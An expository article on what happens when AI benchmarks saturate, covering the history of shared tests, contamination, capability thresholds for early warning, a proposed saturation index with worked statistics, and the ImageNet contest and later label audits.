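# What happens to shared AI benchmarks and competitions once AI saturates them

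## What shared tests and competitions do for a field

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. In MNIST, a well-known benchmark from 1998, a system has to name the handwritten digit in each small grey image, and its score is the share it gets right. Anyone can download many benchmarks from the internet. Others are competitions with a deadline and sometimes a prize. Researchers in computer vision spent much of the 2010s competing on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and biologists have held CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, every two years since 1994. Technology executives now recite benchmark scores to shareholders, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems on why such tests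 have worked. Several AI developers also use test scores to judge whether a new model has become dangerous.

Once AI systems solve nearly all of a benchmark, it can no longer separate a good system from a better one. Current methods read about 99.87% of MNIST's digits correctly, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that researchers now regard it as essentially solved. How much a field loses then depends on what people were using the benchmark for.

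### The parts of a shared test

Freiesleben and Zezulka break a benchmark into four parts: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split between building systems and judging them, a rule that turns answers into a number, and a public ranking. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) adds a means of authenticating the result. Someone has to check that the score is real, preferably someone who didn't build the system.

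Most of the checking relies on held-out test sets, which are test items whose answers the organisers keep from the people who build the systems. The Virtual Cell Challenge, which the Arc Institute, a research organisation, launched in June 2025, is typical. Entrants predict how a cell reacts when an experimenter silences one of its genes. According to Chen's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, the organisers released data on 150 genes for training and 50 more for a live leaderboard, and kept back another 100 for the final ranking.

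The statistics behind this are simple. Give a system f a test of n items, where item i has the question xᵢ and the correct answer yᵢ. Let ℓ be the penalty for a wrong answer (in the simplest case, 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit). The measured error is the average penalty:

error(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

People want to know the average error f would make on new items of the same kind, which can differ from the measured error. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three assumptions under which the measured error is a fair estimate of this average: the test items are independent of the system, they are drawn independently from a single population, and there are enough of them.

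Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It breaks the assumption that the test items are independent of the system, and it has become hard to avoid now that developers train language models, which learn to predict text, on large parts of the internet. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) cites a commonly used training dataset that turned out to contain items from GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests. A model trained on those items can answer them from memory. The Max Planck essay compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed better for the exam, and proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the test.

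Organisers often also publish a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. How much it means to beat the baseline depends on those conditions. Models passed GLUE's human baseline within a year, as *PhysicsBench* (2026) recounts, but the people tested were not experts.

### From punched cards to the common task framework

Around 1960, several American laboratories had methods for reading handwritten characters by computer, but each had tested only its own. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punched cards and ran other people's methods on them. According to Orr and Kang, Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but it scored 19.6% on the shared cards. Highleyman then offered to mail the data to anyone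 who would pay for copying and postage. Bledsoe, working with the same cards, trained his method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which was probably the first documented split between training and test data.

Shared tests became the norm because of a funding crisis. John Pierce, a senior figure at Bell Labs, wrote in 1969 that people in speech recognition behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", and from about 1975 to 1986 US research money for speech recognition and machine translation disappeared. The money came back through Charles Wayne, a manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Wayne answered Pierce's criticism with a system of evaluation in which DARPA would define the task precisely and a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would produce the test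 data and score the results. This system became known as the common task framework.

Few people liked the common task method at first. Some officials doubted that measurement could rescue a hopeless project, and some researchers complained that it felt like "being in first grade again". But laboratories that had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, and some groups joined without any DARPA money. Error rates tended to fall by a fixed percentage each year, toward a floor that depended on the task and the quality of the data. Interactive AI Magazine attributed the programme's successes to the method together with aggressive numerical targets and strong multiyear funding, so the tests should not get all the credit.

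### Coordination

DARPA's evaluations helped coordinate research. When everyone uses the same score, researchers can see where to work, funders can see whom to back, and outsiders can follow the field's progress without reading the papers. Orr and Kang point out that before this evaluation framework existed, funders had to take the engineers' word for whether a project was on track.

For researchers, much of the value of shared tests is in learning which approaches to abandon. John Moult, who started CASP, told Chen that some past enthusiasms in his field would have occupied people for years "if we hadn't shown very clearly" that they were "duds."

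Goodhart's law describes the known drawback of this kind of coordination: once people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure. For example, in 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, launched the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. The winning team reached that goal in 2009 with a chain of 104 algorithms. Orr and Kang report that Netflix never used the result because the added accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort.

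The winning score was genuine, though. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* looked at more than 100 contests on the platform Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly checked their progress against a public ranking while a separate test set, used once, decided the final ranking. It compared the two rankings and found little evidence that entrants had tailored their systems to the public one. Hidden test data can keep scores from being inflated in this way, but it can't ensure that a higher score is the right goal.

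### Early warning

People use tests for early warning by choosing a score in advance and watching for AI to pass it while the corresponding harm is still out of reach. The chosen score is tied to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. One such ability is guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes such thresholds as a common element of policies at companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia.

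Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level of ability. The alert is meant to trigger if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google calls the margin between the two a "safety buffer", and if progress speeds up, it may test more often or move the alert. Developers publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a model and describes its tests and risk judgments. A recent example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has chapters on weapons and cybersecurity and a section on testing by outsiders.

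A test score is weaker evidence of a model's danger than of its rank against other models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capabilities are only an indirect proxy for risk. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why using the image of a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which some harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the rungs are that actor's skills, money, materials and access. A model that explains uranium enrichment adds a rung, but the actor still has no centrifuges. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general point as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A. Inferring real-world danger from a test score takes far more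 assumptions than ranking two systems on similar tasks.

### One scoreboard, three readers

Suppose a test has 400 tasks, each requiring a system to find a security flaw in a piece of software and write a program that exploits it. An outside institute keeps the answers, runs every system itself and publishes the results once a year. Security professionals, given eight hours per task, solve 70%. Experts believe that a system scoring 85% could help an amateur break into a hospital's network, so the regulator has set its alert at 60%. All the numbers are invented.

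| Year | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | University team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% | 17% |
| 2 | 41% | 38% | 19% |
| 3 | 63% | 66% | 24% |
| 4 | 97% | 98% | 31% |

In year 2, Laboratory A's engineers see that Laboratory B has nearly tripled its score. They find out that B now lets its system run code and read the error messages, and they copy the idea. A funder who cannot judge the code can still see in the last column that the university team gained two points in a year when both laboratories gained about twenty, which is a reason to ask questions and perhaps to move money.

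The regulator's staff track the highest score in each row, regardless of who holds it. That score passes 60% in year 3, after rising 25 points in a year. At that pace, it will reach 85% in about nine months.

### Four conditions

For one test to serve all these readers it has to meet four conditions: headroom, comparability over time, an independent scorer and lead time.

Headroom is the distance between the best score so far and the highest attainable score. By year 4 it has shrunk to two points. Laboratory B leads by four tasks out of 400, a gap that luck in the choice of tasks could easily produce, so nobody can tell whose methods are better. The regulator's staff know that both laboratories have passed 85%, but they can't tell whether a system is slightly or far above the danger level, because it would get almost the same score either way.

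Comparability over time means that a given score stands for the same ability from one year to the next. Imagine that the institute had swapped in harder tasks before year 3. The laboratories could still have compared themselves with each other, but the regulator's 60% would have lost its meaning. Evidence from real benchmarks points the same way. The Max Planck essay reports that when researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on a deliberately different set of images, the designs came out in the same order, whereas accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. Coordination can live on rankings. Early warning needs the absolute number, which is the more fragile of the two. (Rankings have troubles of their own on newer tests that combine many tasks, where adding a weak model to the list can reorder the leaders.)

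Even when the tasks stay the same, a score depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and computing budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, on which the language model GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5% of the time. Another team built better software around the same model and got 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A regulator who took the 71% for a later model's score would have seen a leap in ability, though the model had not changed.

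The case for an independent scorer goes back to the 19.6% result on Highleyman's cards. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use rankings of language models, describes more recent problems, including selective disclosure of results and unequal access to data. Developers are tempted to report high scores on tests used to coordinate a field's work, but on a test of dangerous abilities a low score is more convenient. A developer can get a low score without cheating, by putting little effort into eliciting those abilities.

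Lead time, the time between a warning signal and the harm it warns of, matters only for early warning. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can count on it. Developers assume that milder "precursor" abilities will appear well before the dangerous ones, but the gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, or one breakthrough may bring both at once. On the invented scoreboard, the precursors came first and the alert worked as planned in year 3, but progress then sped up to 32 points a year. If that gain was spread evenly over the year, the best system would have passed 85% after about seven months, while a hospital that needed a year to replace its software was still exposed. The regulator, which received results once a year, would have learned of it five months after that.

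## How saturation is defined and measured

In the last row of the invented scoreboard, Laboratory A scored 97% and Laboratory B 98%, too close to tell whose system was better. Researchers call such a test saturated, though some have used the word for any test on which AI has caught up with people. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter definition with two conditions. The top models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable, meaning that the gaps between them could be due to chance, and the best score must be close to the test's ceiling. If the top scores are indistinguishable but the best is still far below the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnated rather than saturated.

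The difference matters because a stagnated test can start to distinguish between models again, so a regulator watching one would still see the next jump in ability. When presenting the study in June 2026, Akhtar and Reuel gave the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Models clustered below the ceiling on it until a breakthrough in design separated them.

Matching human performance on a benchmark is different from saturating it. The security professionals in the invented example solved 70% of the tasks, so a system that matched them would still have had 30 points of headroom, and the test could have kept ranking better systems. Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their definition of saturation for this reason, and because many benchmarks have no human baselines or inconsistently measured ones.

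Contamination is different again, because it concerns how a model got its score. Models can still score very differently on a test whose answers have leaked if some memorised more of it than others, and even a test that never leaked will saturate once models are good enough at the task. But contamination can make a test look saturated before models are that good. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a check in which the language model GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones.

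### Three causes of a plateau

Earlier counts of worn-out benchmarks could not distinguish saturation from stagnation, because the two look the same on a graph of record scores. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published scores. They used a small neural network to sort the curves of record scores by shape. Of 1,079 curves, 460 rose steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before a sudden jump.

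Ott and colleagues list three possible causes of a flat curve: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores have hit the ceiling. They did not try to work out which cause applied to each curve, so 378 is not a count of saturated tests. Of the 619 curves with a long flat stretch, 39% belonged to the group that later jumped, so at least in those years, a flat curve was poor evidence that progress on a test was over.

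Ott and colleagues checked a sample of 365 papers and estimated that the website held only about a third of all record results, and a few missing records can make a steady climb look like a plateau followed by a leap. They also sorted only curves with at least five records over at least a year, which would have excluded the fastest cases of saturation, where one or two systems saturated a benchmark immediately.

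### Why scores flatten near the top

Even if models improve at a constant pace, their scores on a fixed test will not. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the relationship with a formula similar to those of item response theory, the branch of statistics that exam designers use to compare candidates and questions:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability, which depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

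When α = 1, one more unit of capability raises the score of a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty from 50% to 73%. The same gain raises the score of a model three units above that difficulty only from 95% to 98%, because that model has few wrong answers left to correct.

Random error in scores also shrinks near the top, which helps a little, but it shrinks more slowly than the score gap between two models. At a score of s, the slope of the curve is s(1 − s), while the random error is proportional to the square root of s(1 − s). The number of items needed to separate two models a small, fixed distance apart in capability is therefore proportional to 1/(s(1 − s)). A test needs about five times as many items at scores around 95% as at 50%, and about 25 times as many at 99%.

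The curve is also flat at the bottom, so a test can be useless because it is too hard. On multiple-choice tests, guessing raises the floor well above zero. With four options per question, guessing earns 25% on average, so only the remaining 75 points measure anything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds a term for guessing to the formula.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) wastes fewer items by choosing them to suit the model. This extends a test's useful life, but it can't help once the test has no items hard enough for the best models.

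### Wrong answers in the key

The logistic curve climbs towards 100%, but many tests have a lower ceiling because their answer keys contain errors (ImageNet is a well-known case). Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of a test's 500 items. A model that answers every question correctly will score 96%, so a model at 95% has one point of headroom left, not five. A model can score above 96% only by giving wrong answers that match the key.

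Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this effect to find the bad items. They fit a separate curve to each item, giving the probability P that a model of ability θ matches the key:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, and c is the floor, which mostly reflects guessing. The upper limit d is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. It is close to 1 for a sound item, even a very hard one, but low for an item with a wrong key, because strong models give the right answer and are marked wrong.

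Land and Bikel used answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. They fitted each item once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, then ranked the items by how much better the fit was with d at 0. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, reviewed the 200 highest-ranked items using assessments from several other strong models, and judged that 95% had wrong answer keys. The figure therefore measures agreement among AI systems rather than agreement with human experts. Some of the errors are clear without an expert, such as a preferred answer about business etiquette in Japan which claimed that women take the lead in meetings.

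Errors also spread because people often build new benchmarks from old ones. Land and Bikel found mistakes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in later benchmarks that had copied its items. A new test can therefore have an unmeasured ceiling below 100% from the start.

Errors in an answer key can help identify models that have learned the test, because a model that has learned the subject instead has no reason to reproduce them. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to grade other models' answers, agreed with the key on 78% of the detected errors, compared with 38% for similar models. They suspect contamination or tuning to the benchmark, but cannot tell which from the answers alone.

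### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues use public leaderboards to calculate how closely the top scores are bunched, as a number between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a test has n = 500 items, the best model scores s₁ = 95%, and the fifth-best scores s₅ = 93%.

The calculation starts with the standard error, the typical amount by which luck moves a score:

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s)/n_eff), where n_eff = n^0.5

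Ordinary statistics would divide by n, the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that the result depends less on the size of the test, which means that 500 items count as about 22.4. The standard error of the gap between the two models is then:

SE_Δ = √((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07)/22.4) ≈ 0.071

Dividing the gap by this error gives the normalized gap R, and R gives the saturation index S:

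R = (0.95 − 0.93)/0.071 ≈ 0.28

S = exp(−R²) ≈ 0.92

S is close to 1 when the gap is much smaller than the error, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "very high" when S is at least 0.9 (as in the example), high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below that.

If all 500 items count, the error of the gap falls to 0.015, R rises to 1.33, and S drops to about 0.17, which is low, even though the test and the scores are the same. Switching from √n to n multiplies R² by √n, so the effect is larger on bigger tests. The table applies both settings to five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as illustrations. The √n column gives their published values, and the last column gives the values from their formula when every item counts.

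| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth model | S with √n | S with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

The top five models on Math-500 all score between 98.2% and 99.2%, so the benchmark is saturated by any sensible reading, but its label would be "low" if the full item count were used.

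The cautious setting has some justification, because leaderboard scores vary for reasons besides the choice of items, such as different prompts and grading methods, which the ordinary formula leaves out. But the square root is a convention, not based on any measurement of that extra noise. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions and probably missed many of the same ones, which would make the real uncertainty smaller.

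The labels also fit poorly with a significance test in the same paper, which treats top models as indistinguishable if the gap between them is less than 1.96 standard errors. At that threshold (R = 1.96) the index is only 0.02, so most of the "low" group falls where the test can't distinguish the top models. In the worked example, R stays below 1.96 under both settings, so the label changes but the conclusion that 500 items can't reliably separate 95% from 93% does not. For benchmarks of equal size, changing the exponent never changes which one ranks as more bunched, so the index is safer for ordering similar benchmarks than for declaring any one of them saturated.

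A larger gap between the definition and the index is that the index does not measure distance from the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index value in the table, 0.99, although its top scores are only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like stagnation.

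### Sixty benchmarks

To see how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that major developers, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, released between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept text-only ones with clear scoring, regular use and a decent leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, for a final set of 60. A team of 23 people recorded 14 properties of the benchmarks, such as age, language and who wrote the questions. The study tested six hypotheses: that benchmarks take longer to saturate if they are private, multilingual, written by people, open-ended, free of templates, or young and little used.

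Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. A high index means that the top five models have similar scores, but some of these benchmarks may still leave plenty of room for improvement. The count would also be smaller if every test item had full weight.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated by this measure, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included all the properties, however, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that years of work against a fixed target bring the scores closer together. The result on test size is partly arithmetic, because the formula includes the number of items and gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores. The figure for young benchmarks is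 worrying for anyone who wants a warning signal to last, because it means many had stopped separating the top models within two years.

Most of the features thought to protect tests from saturation did little. Open-ended tests fared no better than those with fixed options, and tests without templates fared no better than those with them. Multilingual tests seemed more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

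Expert authorship is the most promising exception. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and a few, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), still distinguished between models after years of use. But crowdsourced tests were older overall, so the study can't fully separate the effect of authorship from that of age. Experts also tend to write harder questions, and difficulty alone would delay saturation.

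### What four private tests can show

According to the study's abstract, hiding test data "shows no protective effect", and Akhtar and Reuel listed private test sets under "myth busting" in their presentation. This claim is based on a comparison of 56 public benchmarks with four private ones.

Even if none of the four private benchmarks had been among the 29 saturated ones, the result would have missed the usual 5% standard for significance, because four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6.5% of the time. Akhtar and colleagues compared the spread of index values rather than a yes-or-no count, which makes better use of the data, but they still had only four private benchmarks. They found no sign that secrecy prevents saturation, but their study was too small to rule out a substantial benefit.

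The main reason to hide a test is to prevent contamination, not saturation. Truong and colleagues, including Reuel and Sanmi Koyejo, who both worked on the saturation study, argue for keeping questions and answers private while publishing what a test measures and how its makers validated it. Even then, the questions may not stay private, because an evaluator testing a commercial model has to send them to the developer's servers, where the developer can log them.

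### Does a saturated test mean a solved task?

Saturation is good news when the test is valid. If the best models get nearly everything right on such a test, they can do the task, and researchers should move on to something harder. That is about right for reading the digits in MNIST. Akhtar and colleagues agree in principle, calling saturation a neutral phenomenon that becomes a problem only when it doesn't reflect mastery. But validity can't be assumed, since 40 of the 60 benchmarks in their sample had documented quality problems, such as contamination, ambiguous questions or wrong answers.

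A near-perfect score does not show that a model is reliable, even on a test whose answer key has been corrected. When models stall a few points short of 100%, people tend to blame the answer key and retire the test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) tested this explanation by relabelling parts of fifteen "saturated" benchmarks so that a perfect score became attainable, and found that label errors did not account for all the remaining failures. Small error rates add up when a system has to complete many steps in a row. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will finish 50 steps without an error 36% of the time. At 99.8% per step, it will do so 90% of the time. These two systems would be hard to distinguish using a test with 4% of its answer key wrong.

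The reply is also weak for early warning, because two models that have both mastered a test can differ greatly on harder problems that the test doesn't contain. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) looked for signs of such differences in the models' transcripts, the full records of how they worked through each item. The study used items that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved, and showed an AI judge only correct solutions. The judge compared transcripts in pairs to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder items. Its error was about a fifth of that of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones.

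That baseline is weak, since new models are usually better than old ones, and three simpler methods of reading the transcripts did not clearly beat it. Still, the result shows that equal scores on a saturated test can hide measurable differences in ability. The method was least dependable when ability changed quickly. Judges calibrated on the previous generation underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. A regulator relying on those judges would have missed the kind of jump that an alert threshold is supposed to catch.

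## ImageNet and the end of its contest

ImageNet is the usual example of a benchmark that was useful until AI saturated it. Its contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Over those years the winners' error rate at naming objects in photographs fell from 28.2% to 2.25%, and the organisers then ended the contest. Researchers still report ImageNet scores, and several teams have re-examined the test images to find out how meaningful the last few points of improvement were.

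### Five guesses per photograph

The contest used only part of ImageNet, which by August 2014 held 14.2 million photographs in 21,841 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers picked 1,000 categories, which from 2012 included 120 breeds of dog. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.28 million labelled photographs and could check their progress on a validation set of another 50,000, whose labels they also received. The final ranking depended on 100,000 test photographs, whose labels the organisers kept secret. A server scored the guesses entrants sent in.

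Each photograph had one official label, even if it showed several things. A system that answered "apple" for a picture of an apple and a strawberry could lose the point because the label happened to be "strawberry". The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per photograph and counted the top-5 error:

error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

N is the number of photographs, Cᵢ is the official label of photograph i, and cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅ are the five guesses. The penalty d is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise, and taking the minimum means one right guess out of five is enough. The organisers also tried counting only the first guess (top-1 error) and giving smaller penalties for near misses, such as the wrong breed of dog. All three measures ranked the entrants in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only the top-5 error.

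The organisers replaced 321 of the contest's categories in 2011, and in 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds. They did not change the classification data after that, according to the rules for the last contest (ImageNet, 2017), so the scores from 2012 to 2017 all refer to the same task and photographs. Few benchmarks have scores that can be compared so well over time.

### The jump of 2012

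The table shows the winners among teams that used only the contest's training data. The errors up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues. The later errors and the number of entries each year come from the organisers' closing slides, Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, except the 2015 error, for which Freiesleben and Zezulka give a more exact figure. The "logistic gain" column shows the change in capability since the year before, calculated from the errors using the S-shaped curve from the previous section. With α = 1, capability minus difficulty is ln((1 − error)/error).

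| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Logistic gain | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | | | 35 |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.12 | 15 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.57 | 29 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.39 | 81 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 0.61 | 123 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 0.66 | 157 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 172 |
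| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.7 | 0.30 | 115 |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. It was a convolutional neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable numbers (60 million in AlexNet) that learns visual features from raw pixels. Its rivals relied on hand-designed features, an approach that had nearly stalled. The 2012 runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, and the next two teams finished within a percentage point of it.

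AlexNet's lead over the runner-up was therefore 9.8 points. Freiesleben and Zezulka put it at about 11, which fits a second AlexNet entry, trained on extra ImageNet photographs, that had an error rate of 15.3%. In *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, Li and Krishna (2022) mistakenly write that AlexNet's accuracy was 41% higher than the runner-up's. The second AlexNet entry's error rate was 41% lower than the runner-up's.

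The field reacted at once. In 2013, 24 teams took part, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority of their entries used deep convolutional networks. The review *Academic competitions* (2023) points out that the contest gave the new methods a solid test bed but did not produce them. Neural networks had existed for decades, and in the contest one had beaten every other entry on the same hidden photographs, scored by a server.

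AlexNet's 2012 result was the contest's clearest sign of progress, but probably not its largest advance. On the logistic scale, the improvement to ResNet in 2015 was slightly larger, though it cut the error rate by only 3.1 percentage points because the rate was already down to 6.7%. The comparison is rough because the organisers changed some categories between 2011 and 2012. A funder who knew nothing about computer vision could have seen in 2012 that something had happened, but by 2015 would have needed to know how to interpret small changes in an already low error rate.

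### The person behind the 5%

ResNet's result also made news because it beat the human baseline. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still puts the error of "a trained human" at about 5% and describes ResNet as the first system to do better. That 5% is the error rate of one person, whom the organisers' closing talk identifies as Andrej Karpathy, a co-author of Russakovsky and colleagues' paper.

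Karpathy practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 from the test set. For each, he chose up to five of the 1,000 categories from a list that showed 13 example pictures per category. He got 5.1% wrong, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, on the same photographs. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. The annotators averaged about one photograph a minute, though some dogs and birds took several minutes.

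Even as an estimate of Karpathy's own error rate, the 5.1% has a margin of about one percentage point either way, because it is based on 1,500 photographs. The larger problem is that it reflects limits of specialist knowledge and memory more than of sight. About 37% of his mistakes involved telling apart similar animals, and another 24% happened because he had not realised that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet's mistakes had different causes, such as small or thin objects and colour filters, which caused people little difficulty.

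Russakovsky and colleagues found that, on 204 photographs labelled by both annotators, at least one annotator was right on all but five, an error of 2.4%. On that tiny sample, a pair of people who always picked the better of their two answers would have beaten ResNet and roughly tied with the last winner in 2017. The date at which machines "passed humans" on ImageNet therefore depends on which people are tested, how much practice they have had, and whether they can work together. It was also a late warning of progress, since machines did not pass the 5% human error rate until 2015, three years after AlexNet.

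### Why the organisers stopped

The last results came out in July 2017, and a team from the company Momenta and the University of Oxford won with a design called SENet. At the closing workshop, Fei-Fei Li, who had started ImageNet, and her long-time collaborator Jia Deng announced that Kaggle would take over the competitions. In their talk, *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), they gave as reasons that "democratizing data is vital to democratizing AI" and that Kaggle had a community of more than a million data scientists. Li and Krishna later wrote instead that the contest ended once the best models reached superhuman accuracy. According to Alex Berg, another organiser, the team had tried to retire one part of the challenge as early as 2014, but companies including Google and Facebook liked having a single number to point to.

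The test was not quite saturated by then under the strict definition of Akhtar and colleagues. SENet's error was 2.25% and the runner-up's was 2.48%. With 100,000 test photographs, that gap is more than three standard errors, so luck in the choice of photographs is unlikely to explain it. But the gap amounts to only 230 photographs. When the organisers had checked 1,500 test labels by hand, they found five wrong, which would mean roughly 330 wrong labels in the whole test set. The labels were therefore not accurate enough to show that SENet's better score meant better recognition.

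Other parts of the contest still had much room for improvement. The detection task required systems to find and outline every object from 200 categories. The winning score rose from 0.23 in 2013 to 0.73 in 2017, where 1 is perfect. The winning score for following objects through video was only 0.64. The organisers ended the annual competition for these tasks at the same time, although a yearly independent ranking would still have been informative.

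Li and Deng wanted the field to move from naming objects to understanding scenes. Their example was a photograph of a man weighing himself while somebody behind him presses a foot on the scale and others laugh. A system that only labels the people and the scale misses why the others are laughing. The classification data is now on Kaggle, and ImageNet's website still provides the rest on request.

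### What the audits found

After seven years of competition on similar data, and five on identical data, one worry was that researchers had tuned their systems to the test. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models kept largely the same order. If the progress had come from tuning to the old photographs, the newest models should have lost their lead, but they kept it, so the progress was real. The absolute scores were again less stable than the ranking. An alert set at 80%, for example, could trigger on one test set but not the other, even though both followed the same procedure.

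The new test set could not reveal problems in ImageNet's collection procedure because it was built with the same procedure. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, kept the original validation photographs and collected new labels more carefully. Recent models' gains were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the original ones. Some of the apparent progress among the top models was in predicting how ImageNet's labellers had labelled the images. Beyer and colleagues thought their labels had fixed most of the errors and made the benchmark useful again.

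Researchers still disagree about how many labels are wrong. A hand check by Russakovsky and colleagues suggests 0.3%. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt and colleagues, 2021) estimated that at least 3.3% were wrong on average across ten popular test sets, based on labels that an algorithm flagged as suspicious and people then checked. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reported that about 12% were wrong in ImageNet's validation set, after seven trained annotators relabelled all of it. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

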